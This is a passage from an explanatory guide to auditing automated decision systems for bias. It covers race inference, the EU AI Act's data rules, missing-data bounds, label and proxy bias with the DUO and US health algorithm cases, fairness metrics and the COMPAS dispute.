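Group totals worked well here because the rule was simple. Four types of education, five age bands and eight distances make 160 combinations, and most of the totals were large enough to use. A model with hundreds of inputs would divide the same students into groups too small for a statistics office to release their totals. An auditor could still ask for totals at each level of the risk score, but the statistics office would then have to link the scores to its own records, which requires a legal basis and takes time.

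### Inferring group from names and addresses

When nobody has asked people their race and their data cannot be linked to official records, auditors in the United States often estimate race from surnames and addresses. The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines two sets of census figures. Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are White and 40% are Black, and a neighbourhood contains 1 in every 10,000 White Americans and 4 in every 10,000 Black Americans. Multiplying the figures gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for White and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for Black. The probability that a resident with that surname is Black is therefore 1.6 ÷ (0.6 + 1.6), or about 0.73.

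The calculation assumes that, within a racial group, surnames are unrelated to where people live. Relatives who live near each other break that assumption. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) tested a version that also uses first names, comparing its results with the self-reported race of 1.85 million North Carolina voters. Of the 433,825 Black voters, the method correctly identified 280,480 (65%) as Black and labelled 140,072 as White.

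These errors increased the measured disparity. The researchers assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same postal area. Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than White voters' when the researchers used self-reported race, and $3.42 higher when they used inferred race.

Mixing up the groups should have made the gap smaller, since each inferred group contains people from the others. Xin and colleagues calculated that this effect alone would have reduced the gap to $1.71. But the errors and the premiums both varied with the racial make-up and wealth of neighbourhoods, and this pushed the estimate up. The premiums in this study could differ only by place, age and sex, so the distortion may be smaller for decisions that depend less on location. An auditor who uses inferred race cannot assume that the measured disparity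 is an underestimate or an overestimate. Where possible, the auditor should check the method on a sample of people who have reported their own race.

In the EU, inferring race from applicants' photographs could be illegal. The AI Act bans systems that use biometric data, such as facial images, to sort individuals by race (text in Osborne Clarke). An auditor should take legal advice before relying on the Act's exception for labelling lawfully acquired datasets.

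Any record of people's race, whether reported or inferred, creates risks. Osoba and colleagues list re-identification of individuals from published totals, reuse of the data for discrimination, and loss of users' trust. They note that these harms most affect the people the measurement is meant to protect.

LinkedIn avoids keeping such a file. One team holds estimated probabilities of each member's race, and another holds the ranking system's outcomes. Their computers match members through encrypted identifiers and add up the results without decrypting them. A member with a 0.73 probability of being Black counts as 0.73 of a person in the total for Black members, and the company assigns nobody a race. The system decrypts only the totals, then deletes the individual data. This reduces the privacy risk, but the totals are only as accurate as the estimates from names and addresses. Both teams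 also work for LinkedIn, so outsiders still have to check how the company produced the figures before relying on them.

### What Article 4a of the AI Act permits

EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health, sexual orientation, political opinions and trade union membership. An organisation therefore needs a special legal basis to test for bias by ethnic origin or disability. Age and sex are not special categories, as Holstege and colleagues point out, so an organisation can usually analyse them under the ordinary rules.

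The original AI Act gave that legal basis only to providers of high-risk systems. The 2026 amendments added Article 4a, which extends it to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. For example, an employer that uses a vendor's hiring tool can now rely on it. The EU explains in the amending regulation that deployers' own actions can cause bias too. It also wanted providers to be able to start testing before their high-risk duties begin.

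The processing must be strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and the organisation must meet six conditions:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective;
- technical limits restrict reuse of the data, and the organisation protects it with up-to-date security measures such as replacing names with codes;
- only authorised people bound by confidentiality have access, and the organisation documents that access;
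- no other party receives or can access the data;
- the organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
- its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not do.

Strict necessity requires more than convenience. In the Dutch case, group totals from the statistics office were enough to show a disparity, which suggests that an agency with access to similar totals might find it hard to justify collecting each student's ethnic origin. It would have a stronger case if it wanted to know whether a correction had worked for a small group whose totals the office withholds.

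For deployers, and for systems outside the high-risk class, the possible bias must also be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Article 4a does not require anyone to look for bias in either case. A deployer that never tests its system by ethnic origin does not breach the article, although it may still be liable under discrimination law for the results.

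The extension was a central concern in the EU data protection authorities' joint opinion of 20 January 2026, according to Pingen in *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards*. A summary on Mondaq reports that the authorities wanted the law to allow such processing only where the risk from bias was "sufficiently serious", but the final article does not contain those words.

Article 4a does not mention auditors, and its ban on access by other parties could keep independent auditors from seeing the data. A cautious auditor could write the calculation, watch the organisation's staff run it on the organisation's computers, and take away only the totals. The auditor would also need to check how staff assembled the data, because an error there would not show in the totals.

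### Bounds for missing group data

An organisation will have gaps in its group data even if it has permission to collect it. Many auditors leave out people whose group is unknown, which amounts to assuming they fared the same as the rest of their group. An auditor can avoid that assumption by calculating the lowest and highest rates that the missing data allow.

Suppose the records identify 100 applicants as women, of whom 40 were successful, and that another 50 applicants did not state their sex. Let *a* be the number of successful women among those 50, and *b* the number of unsuccessful women. The true selection rate for women is

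(40 + *a*) ÷ (100 + *a* + *b*), where *a* + *b* is at most 50.

Women's success rate is lowest, at 40 ÷ 150 = 0.27, if all 50 people are women and none succeeded. It is highest, at 90 ÷ 150 = 0.60, if all 50 are women and all succeeded. If the comparison rate for men is 0.5, the ratio of the two rates is between 0.53 and 1.2. Leaving out the 50 people gives a ratio of 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8, exactly at the four-fifths line, but the data are compatible with both a large disadvantage for women and an advantage.

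The auditor can often narrow the range, because an organisation that doesn't know an applicant's sex usually knows whether the applicant succeeded. If 20 of the 50 succeeded and 30 did not, the lowest rate for women is 40 ÷ 130 = 0.31 and the highest is 60 ÷ 120 = 0.5. The ratio then lies between 0.62 and 1.

These figures treat the men's rate as fixed, but any of the 50 unknown cases who are not women could be men, which would change the men's rate too. Suppose the men's rate of 0.5 comes from 50 successes among 100 known men, and that everyone in the example is either a man or a woman. If the 30 unsuccessful people are women and the 20 successful ones are men, the ratio falls to 0.31 ÷ 0.58 = 0.53. If the 30 are men and the 20 are women, the ratio rises to 0.5 ÷ 0.38 = 1.3. A careful auditor calculates both rates using the same assumed division of the unknown cases.

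The bounds account for missing group labels but not for chance, which has a larger effect in small samples. Gerchick and colleagues applied such bounds in a survey of 116 published New York audits. Similar reasoning applies when race is inferred. Kallus and colleagues, cited by Xin and colleagues, showed that inferred labels alone generally support only a range of possible disparities.

To calculate the bounds, the auditor needs an exact count of unknown cases for every figure in the report. In the Barcelona audit, this count is unclear for gender. Galdón-Clavell reports that 24% of the records lack gender, but also gives more than 240,000 records each for men and women. Those figures cannot both describe the same 497,000 records.

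### Disability and inaccessible systems

Disability is harder to capture in group statistics than sex or age. Information about it is usually health data, so the legal restrictions apply, and many people prefer not to disclose it to an employer or a bank. Disabilities also differ widely. A timed test may be a barrier for someone with dyslexia, and a video interview may be one for someone who is deaf. An average over all disabled applicants can hide both problems.

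A person may also be unable to use the system at all, and then there is no score to analyse. At the invented retailer from the decision map, 1,000 people start an application, 60 give up and 400 pass the threshold. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 have a disability, and 40 of them give up because the form does not work with their screen reader or closes before they can finish. Of the 60 who complete it, 24 pass, a rate of 40%. Of the other 900 people, 880 complete the form and 376 of them pass, a rate of 43%. The impact ratio among completed applications is 0.94, which looks fair. Among everyone who started, the pass rates are 24% and 42%, and the ratio is 0.57.

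The retailer is unlikely to know that 40 of the 60 people who gave up had a disability, and anyone who couldn't open the form isn't counted in the 1,000. The auditor therefore needs other evidence. Disabled people can try to complete the whole process with the equipment they normally use, while the auditor notes where they get stuck. The auditor can also check where people abandon the form, what adjustments they request, how long staff take to answer those requests, and whether there is another way to apply. EU law requires employers to make reasonable accommodation for individual disabled people, so one well-documented case of a blocked applicant can matter even without group statistics.

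### Asking affected people what fairness means

Consultation can include trials with disabled users, and auditors can also ask affected people which groups to compare and what would count as fair treatment. In most earlier research, participants chose between ready-made fairness measures or between models. Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, let people write their own criteria.

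Researchers recruited 18 people with no training or professional experience in AI and held a session of about 95 minutes with each. The participants considered a model that rated people's credit as good or bad, which the researchers had trained on a standard set of 1,000 German cases. They first explained in their own words what fairness meant to them. The researchers then showed them eight existing fairness measures as examples and helped them turn their ideas into tests that a computer could run on the model.

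The participants produced 47 criteria, of which 29 concerned results, such as whether people in unskilled jobs who were in fact creditworthy had the same chance of a good rating as others. The other 18 concerned procedure, such as which information the model used and how much weight it gave each item. Fifteen of the 47 criteria applied an existing measure unchanged. Only two of these concerned age or gender, and the other 13 concerned features that the law does not protect. One participant wanted to protect both people under 25 and people over 65, although tests on this dataset usually protect only the young.

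An auditor could use such answers to extend the list of groups and decide which inputs need a justification. The answers do not show how the general public understands fairness, because the sample was small, the researchers recruited through a university, and the average age was 31. Twelve participants had previously had a loan approved and five had no experience of loans, so people whom lenders had refused were probably under-represented. Seeing the eight measures first may also have influenced what participants wrote.

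Some of their criteria would not achieve what they wanted. Ten only excluded information such as gender or whether the applicant had a telephone from the model's training, but other data can still stand in for gender. In asking for these exclusions, however, they were also objecting to the use of irrelevant personal information, and they could still object to it even if the results for men and women were equal.

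Auditors can also use consultation to learn about people who are missing from the data. Someone who gave up on an application can explain why, and an organisation that works with older jobseekers may know that those jobseekers have stopped using a website. The auditor should record how participants were found, who declined to take part and what changed in the audit as a result. If the organisation under audit chose all the participants, the report should disclose that.

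## Review of the data, the labels and the proxies

Even when every group appears in the data, the records about some groups may be wrong or may measure something other than what the decision is about. A data review looks for both problems and for proxies, which are inputs that carry information about a protected characteristic without naming it.

### Where the data came from and how staff cleaned them

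For each dataset, the auditor should establish who collected it, when, where and for what purpose. Audits often omit this information. New York's Local Law 144 does not specify which data an audit must use, according to Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. The group breakdowns in some published audits made them suspect that the data did not come from New York. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, whose company sells software for these audits, would limit the data to the past twelve months of hiring relevant to the city.

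Training data lack outcomes for people who were refused or never investigated, and comparing the data with the population won't reveal this gap. A lender learns who repays only among the people it lent to, and a benefits office finds fraud only among the people it investigated. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO (2023), lists refused borrowers and undetected fraud among its examples of unrepresentative data. If a lender used to refuse most applicants from one district, its files contain few people from there who had the chance to repay.

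Cleaning can also remove a larger share of one group than another. Suppose a file has 1,000 records, 100 of them for recent migrants, and staff delete every record without a previous address. If 40 of the migrants and 45 of the other 900 people lack one, the migrants' share of the file falls from 10% to 6.6% (60 ÷ 915). Filling gaps with estimates or merging dissimilar categories can also introduce bias. The auditor should ask for the number of records in each group before and after every cleaning step.

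### Whether the label measures what the decision is about

The label is the outcome a model learns to predict. An employer wants to know who would do a job well, but its files show only whom it hired, how long they stayed and how managers rated them. If managers rate women lower for the same work, a model that predicts the ratings perfectly will also rate women lower.

Amsterdam's model for checking welfare applications had a similar weakness. The city trained it on past investigations, and Lighthouse Reports pointed out that caseworkers might have been more likely to wrongly label non-Dutch people as worth investigating. A model trained on such labels would learn the caseworkers' bias along with any real signs of error.

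To check a label, the auditor writes down the aim of the decision and looks for a second measure closer to that aim. The auditor then compares the groups on that measure among people with the same score. If one group is consistently worse off at the same score, the label probably misses part of that group's need or ability.

### The US health algorithm that predicted cost

The best-known check of this kind concerns software that US health systems use to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used product. They had its inputs, label and scores, along with the patients' later health records, a combination that outside researchers rarely obtain.

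The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk was above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

The software did not use race. Its label was the patient's total medical costs for the year. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer explained that cost is convenient because many datasets include it and it needs no cleaning.

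The score predicted cost almost equally well for the two groups. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker at the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed more severe illness in Black patients.

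Both results can be true because Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year than that of White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of insurance cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, including poor transport, work and childcare demands, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

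The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label. The table shows the patients each model placed in the top 3% for risk.

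| Label | Black patients' share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three labels are defensible and the models performed similarly, yet the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first label to the last. The doctors' judgement made much less difference. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores.

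The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3.7 million patients nationwide. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut that excess to 7,758, an 84% reduction. The researchers and the manufacturer then began an unpaid collaboration to put better labels into a future version of the system. The paper describes that version as a goal, so the 84% reduction is a test result, not a change in patients' care.

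A count of chronic conditions is also an imperfect label, because a patient who seldom sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. If undiagnosed illness is more common among Black patients, the study understates the gap.

### Why deleting the protected characteristic is not enough

The health software excluded race and still produced a racial disparity. An invented hiring example shows how this happens. Past recruiters considered 100 men and 100 women. They hired 50% of the men and 30% of the women, and a career gap made no difference to the hiring rate within either sex. But 60 of the women and 20 of the men had a gap.

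| | Men hired | Women hired | All hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career gap | 10 of 20 | 18 of 60 | 28 of 80 (35%) |
| No career gap | 40 of 80 | 12 of 40 | 52 of 120 (43%) |

Suppose a developer deletes sex from the data and trains a model on career gaps alone. The model learns that people with a gap are less likely to be hired (35%) than people without one (43%). This difference exists only because more of the people with a gap are women. If the employer uses the model to advance everyone without a gap, 80 men and 40 women advance. The impact ratio is 0.5, which is worse than the recruiters' ratio of 0.6.

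Proxies can be hard to recognise. Researchers have found adverse impact even in game-based hiring tests with no demographic inputs. The ICO gives the example of a credit model that rewards correct capitalisation in loan applications and so may penalise people with dyslexia. If an organisation deletes the protected characteristic from every file, the auditor cannot measure the harm. The organisation should therefore keep it out of the model but, where the law allows, available for testing.

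### Testing for proxies

The auditor first tries to predict the protected characteristic from the model's inputs. In the hiring example, guessing "woman" for everyone with a career gap and "man" for everyone else is right for 60 women and 80 men, or 70% of the 200 people, compared with 50% for random guessing. With real data, the auditor tests each input alone and then all of them together, because inputs that are weak predictors individually can be strong predictors in combination. This step requires data on group membership, and EU law limits the use of sensitive data for this purpose.

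If the inputs can predict a protected characteristic, they contain information about it, but the model may not use that information. To find out, the auditor can give everyone the same value for a suspect input, run the existing model again and compare the results. If everyone in the example were recorded as having no career gap, the model would treat them all alike and the disparity would disappear.

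The developer can also retrain the model without the input. A related input may then take its place, such as a history of part-time work instead of the career gap, so it is safer to remove related inputs together as well as one at a time. The auditor compares selection rates and accuracy before and after each removal. If accuracy barely changes, the organisation will struggle to argue that it needs the input.

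A loss of accuracy does not prove that the input is legitimate, because accuracy means agreement with the label. In the example, career gaps help predict whom the recruiters hired only because the gaps help identify women. The auditor should therefore check the label before relying on this comparison.

The last step is to ask whether the input serves a legitimate purpose and whether a less harmful input could serve it too. This follows the EU test for justifying indirect discrimination. Holstege and colleagues cite a case in which the EU's Court of Justice found that Spanish pension rules discriminated indirectly because they treated part-time workers differently and more than 80% of those workers were women.

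An employer might say that a career gap suggests outdated skills. The auditor would ask for evidence of this from data that past recruiters did not shape, and ask whether a short test could measure directly whether an applicant's skills are current. The test would need its own check for disparities.

### The Dutch student grant checks as a proxy case

DUO's rule for finding student grant fraud was simple enough to illustrate each of these steps. It gave each student a score from 0 to 180, with higher scores for vocational students, younger students and those registered close to their parents' address. Staff then went down the list of scored students, chose whom to check, and sent inspectors to their homes.

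In 2019, DUO examined whether the rule discriminated directly and concluded that it did not. *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), by Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation that DUO had hired, found no sign that the agency had ever looked for indirect discrimination. The three inputs had been public since 2012, and the foundation found no record of parliament, journalists or lawyers warning DUO that these inputs could produce bias.

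Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) linked the inputs to origin using totals from the national statistics office. In 2014, 22% of grant recipients had a non-European migration background, meaning that they or a parent were born outside Europe. The share was 63.3% in the two lowest levels of vocational education and 13.2% at universities. It was over 40% among students living within a kilometre of their parents and 11.1% among those more than 50 kilometres away. Age had the opposite effect, since students with this background were older on average and older students received lower scores, but it did not cancel the effect of education level and distance from parents.

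Overall, the rule rated students with a non-European background high risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin. Staff widened the gap when they chose whom to check. Students with a non-European background made up 36.0% of those the rule rated high risk but 63.2% of the 2,810 whom staff chose. They were three times as likely as students of Dutch origin to have a home visit that found no misuse.

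Distance from the parental home probably counted twice, because staff had written instructions to look for students who lived near their parents or with relatives. Algorithm Audit found no evidence of prejudice by individual officials, but it did not investigate what caused the disparity at this stage.

The 2019 data show how a single figure can mislead. That year, students with a non-European background were slightly less likely than students of Dutch origin to be in the high-risk categories (a ratio of 0.9). But the rule put students whose parents' address was unknown in a separate category, which included many students who had themselves migrated. Children of non-European migrants were still over-represented in the high-risk categories, and staff were still 3.6 times as likely to select students with a non-European background for a check.

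DUO's checks found misuse in 38.9% of cases in 2014, compared with 3.6% in a random sample, which is some evidence that they worked. But the higher rate resulted from the whole process, including the choices staff made, so it does not show that each input was necessary. In random samples of 387 students in 2014 and 293 in 2017, Algorithm Audit found no consistent support for using education or age, and support for only some of the distance categories. The samples were too small to show whether misuse was more common in one group than another. DataGuidance reported that the Dutch data protection authority found the criteria rested on "experience and common sense".

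In March 2024, the education minister told the lower house of the Dutch parliament that the checks had discriminated indirectly and that their design lacked a sound justification. The government apologised. On 29 October, a court overturned DUO's decision against one student because the agency had obtained its evidence through discriminatory selection, according to a ministry memo published by the Eerste Kamer (2024), the upper house.

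The following month, the cabinet decided to reverse every financial measure that DUO had taken under the risk-based checks between 2012 and June 2023, according to *Studiefinanciering* (2026), a letter from the education minister at the Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap. LINDA.'s *Studenten krijgen onterechte boetes voor studiebeursfraude terug* reports that more than 10,000 students qualified for refunds and that the government set aside €61 million.

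Whether a better rule would be acceptable is still disputed. Algorithm Audit recommended a fuller justification before DUO used risk profiling again, and thought distance could be a valid criterion if its categories were more precise. Advalvas' *Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude* (2026) reported that a state commission on discrimination went further in June 2026 and advised public bodies to stop data-driven profiling altogether. The commission warned that filtering people by postcode, education or income can easily introduce a forbidden distinction.

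### Causal path analysis

An input can be linked to a protected characteristic in several ways, some easier to defend than others. Sex might affect a credit decision directly, or through income or a career gap. Analysts use causal path analysis to try to separate these routes. The analyst draws a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and the organisation marks each path from the characteristic to the decision as allowed or disallowed. The analyst then estimates how many decisions would change if a person's sex were different but affected the decision only through the disallowed paths.

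Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, tested this on 10,000 synthetic credit applicants. They wrote the rules that generated the data, so they knew the right answer. When they built in a direct penalty for women, the method showed that 43.0% of decisions would change. When sex affected decisions only through debt and credit score, which they had marked as allowed, the figure was zero, even though the model approved 32.1% of men and 25.5% of women.

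The result depends heavily on the diagram. Kareem and Çeliktaş kept the direct penalty in the data but deleted its arrow from the diagram, and the measured harm fell from 43.0% to 1.2%. An organisation that left out the discriminatory path, by mistake or on purpose, would appear to cause almost no harm.

The data often cannot reveal such an omission. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) explains that different causal diagrams can produce identical data, and gives the example of visa records that look the same whether or not religion influences the decision. Experiments and knowledge of the field can help to choose between diagrams, but some assumptions will remain untested.

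Analysts can test how much a hidden factor would change the result. Kareem and Çeliktaş simulated one at several strengths, and the measured harm stayed above their limit of 5%. Their result applies only to the kind of hidden factor they simulated.

Marking a path as allowed is also a judgement about fairness that cannot be settled with data. If women have lower credit scores because lenders treated them unfairly in the past, allowing that path leaves the earlier unfairness out of the measurement. DUO could also have marked type of education as allowed and reported no harm through it. An auditor should ask for a diagram that the organisation fixed before seeing the results, invite an outside expert to draw a rival one, and report the figures for both.

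### What Article 10 of the AI Act requires

Article 10 makes the provider of a high-risk system responsible for much of this review. It is one of the duties that the EU has postponed. The provider must manage its training, validation and test data in a way that covers:

- the origin of the data, how the provider collected them and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection;
- preparation, including labelling, cleaning and merging;
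- assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure;
- the amount and suitability of the data, and any gaps that matter for compliance;
- possible biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and measures to detect, prevent and reduce them.

The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. They must also reflect the place and setting where deployers will use the system.

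A label such as medical cost should appear under the third item in the list, as the assumption that spending measures patients' need for care. But Article 10 sets no numerical test for that assumption, and the providers of most Annex III systems assess their own compliance, so an auditor should ask for the evidence behind the assumption as well as the document that records it.

If a system does not learn from training data, Article 10 applies only to the data used to test it. A rule that officials write themselves, like DUO's, may not count as AI under the Act, but equality law still covers its effects.

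### When the vendor withholds the training data

Article 10 does not give deployers a right to inspect a vendor's training data. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to include information about the data where appropriate, and Article 26 requires deployers to make sure that input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative. The ICO suggests asking suppliers which demographic groups they trained the model on, what bias they found and what fairness tests they ran. A deployer can also ask about the label and how the data were cleaned, and can test the model on its own cases.

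| Subject | What the deployer can show | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Origin and coverage | The vendor's written answers, and how its own applicants compare with the groups the vendor describes | Whether the answers are accurate |
| Label | The vendor's definition, and whether people with equal scores do equally well on the deployer's own measure | Errors in the original labels |
| Proxies | Whether the inputs predict group membership, and whether changing them alters the scores | Whether a model trained without them would work as well |
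| Cleaning | Its own handling of missing or merged data | Whom the vendor removed before training |

The label check is limited in hiring because the employer can measure performance only among the people it hired. If the checks reveal a problem, the deployer can adjust how it uses the scores without needing the training data, or it can negotiate data access and corrections in its contract.

An outside auditor has a similar problem when the client supplies all the data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino propose that regulators choose a small share of audited systems at random and run them with the developers and auditors present, to verify the data. Until regulators do this, the audit report should list what the auditor requested and what the vendor refused. If the vendor won't define the label, the deployer has no basis for claiming that the score measures what its decision is about.

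## What fairness measures can and cannot prove

Fairness measures compare how often a system decides in favour of people in each group (the selection rate) and how often it is wrong about them. All except the selection rate depend on the label, so they are unreliable if the label is biased, as managers' ratings can be.

### The main measures

Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to flag claims that may contain an error, and staff then check every claim, flagged or not. Groups A and B have 1,000 claimants each. The base rate, here the share of claims that really contain an error, is 50% in group A and 20% in group B.

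| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with an error, flagged (true positives, TP) | 400 | 160 |
| Claims with an error, not flagged (false negatives, FN) | 100 | 40 |
| Correct claims, flagged (false positives, FP) | 100 | 40 |
| Correct claims, not flagged (true negatives, TN) | 400 | 760 |

The auditor can calculate most of the common measures from these counts.

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B | Harm if the groups differ |
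|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (here, no flag) | (FN + TN) ÷ all | 50% | 80% | One group gets the favourable result less often |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP ÷ (FP + TN) | 20% | 5% | More people with correct claims in one group face an investigation |
| False negative rate (FNR), or miss rate | FN ÷ (FN + TP) | 20% | 20% | The model overlooks more of one group's errors |
| Precision, or positive predictive value (PPV) | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | 80% | 80% | A flag is weaker evidence against one group |

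The model's precision and miss rate are the same for each group. But group A's impact ratio is 0.50 ÷ 0.80 = 0.63, and its members with correct claims are four times as likely to be investigated.

The harm from each error depends on what the model's "positive" result means. In this example a positive result is a flag, but in hiring it is usually an invitation, so a false negative is a suitable applicant whom the model rejects.

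Calibration applies to models that produce a score. A score is calibrated across groups if, at every value, the same share of each group turns out to have the predicted outcome:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, group A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, group B) for every score s,

where S is the score and Y = 1 means that the outcome occurs. A calibrated score can still have unequal precision above a cut-off. Suppose every flagged claim has either a 60% or a 90% chance of containing an error. If half of group A's flagged claims are in the 90% class, precision is 75%. If only a tenth of group B's are, it is 63%.

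### Matching the measure to the decision

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers equal selection rates suitable for hiring and admissions, where a law or policy may aim at similar proportions from each group, but hard to justify for predicting crime. The measure needs no outcome labels, so an auditor can use it when nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed.

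Equal selection rates can hide unequal treatment of applicants. In *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand*, Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders describe a company with such a poor reputation among women that only very strong female candidates apply. If the company accepts men and women at the same rate, it is holding women to a higher standard.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of where each of the other measures matters. Equal miss rates may matter most in a screening test that leads to a second look, because people the test misses never get one. Equal false positive rates matter in detention, where a false positive means holding someone who would not have offended. Calibration matters when a doctor reads a clinical score and applies one threshold to all patients.

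Calibration is also easy to satisfy with a crude score. A lender could give everyone in a postcode that postcode's average repayment rate as their score. If the groups repay at the same rate within each postcode, the score is calibrated, but it uses no other information about the borrower and may lead the lender to reject good borrowers in poor areas.

*An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that the EU's AI Act requires providers to avoid discriminatory effects but specifies no metric or method. The auditor therefore has to choose a fairness measure and explain the choice in writing.

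### Why the measures conflict

The auditor can't avoid the choice by requiring equality on every measure. Chouldechova showed that, for any group with base rate p,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The formula follows from counting. In a group of N people, pN have the outcome, and the model correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For each of these true positives, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. Dividing the number of false positives by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives the false positive rate.

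With precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2, the benefits example works out as follows:

- group A: 0.5/0.5 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.20;
- group B: 0.2/0.8 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.05.

The agency could cut group A's false positive rate to 5%, but then precision or the miss rate would differ between the groups. If precision stayed at 80%, the model would have to miss 80% of group A's errors. If the miss rate stayed at 20%, precision in group A would have to rise to 94%. All three measures can be equal across groups only if the base rates are equal or the model makes no mistakes.

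Equal selection rates conflict with accuracy too. If the agency flagged 35% of each group, even the best possible model would be wrong about at least 15% of claims in each, because group A would have more errors than flags and group B would have more flags than errors. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) cites a general proof that equal selection rates force a large error on at least one group when base rates differ.

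*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) surveys these results and notes that any two of equal selection rates, equal error rates and calibration are incompatible. It also extends the analysis from particular combinations to any finite checklist of criteria, so adding measures to an audit does not remove the problem.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is software that scores defendants in the United States from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that it was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have a high-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, Black defendants were about half as likely to have a low-risk score.

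Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that its high-risk label had the same precision for both groups. Flores and colleagues found that the scores were calibrated.

Chouldechova analysed ProPublica's data on 3,696 Black and 2,454 White defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that both sides' figures were correct. COMPAS was approximately calibrated and had equal precision at the cut-offs in dispute, but its error rates were unequal. Raising ProPublica's cut-off from 4, which critics had called too low, to 7 did not remove the imbalance.

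Some imbalance in false positive rates was unavoidable because 51% of Black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of White defendants. With these base rates and equal precision and miss rates, the formula gives Black defendants a false positive rate 1.6 times that of White defendants. The model also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders, which raises the ratio further.

A defendant who would not have reoffended has good reason to care about the false positive rate, as does a judge about calibration if she wants a score of 7 to mean the same for everyone. If an audit of COMPAS had reported only one of these measures, readers would have seen the software found fair or unfair without learning that the other measure supported the opposite conclusion.

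Northpointe defended COMPAS with a measure, calibration, that did not answer ProPublica's complaint. That is a better criticism than the one in *Fairness Hacking* (2023), which calls the defence arguably the most famous case of reporting favourable measures and suppressing the rest. This charge seems harsh, since calibration was an established standard in educational and psychological testing long before COMPAS.

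### Replies to the impossibility result

One reply is that the conflict matters less once the auditor knows what the decision does to people. Chouldechova considers a rule that gives high-risk defendants the longest penalty and everyone else the shortest. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between two groups is then the gap between the longest and shortest penalties multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the penalties differ by 12 months and the rates are 20% and 5%, the difference is 12 × 0.15 = 1.8 months. A court that narrowed the range of penalties to 4 months would cut the difference to 0.6 months without changing the model. If a high score led to support instead of punishment, a false positive might do little harm.

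Another proposal is a separate cut-off for each group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives an example with base rates of 50% and 30%. Lowering group B's cut-off to 0.30 raises its false positive rate to 26.9%, the same as group A's, and lowers its miss rate to 26.6%. This makes the error rates equal by wrongly flagging more people in group B, and nobody in group A is better off. If group A's miss rate is also 26.6%, precision is 73% in group A and 54% in group B. Two people with the same score can also get different results because of their group, which may be direct discrimination under EU law.

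A third response is to question the base rates. Reoffending data record only the people the authorities caught. If police watch one group more closely, part of the difference between 51% and 39% may come from policing. The formula would still hold for the recorded outcomes, but equal precision on those records would not mean equal precision in predicting crime.

This argument does not justify editing the data until the base rates match. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a study by Sariola and colleagues in which resampled hiring data appeared to give equal results on the usual measures, but a disparity of about 10% remained when the researchers checked against data from an audit study. The 2026 paper also warns that a single measure can hide the trade-off, and it reports gaps in both selection rates and error rates for every system it covers.

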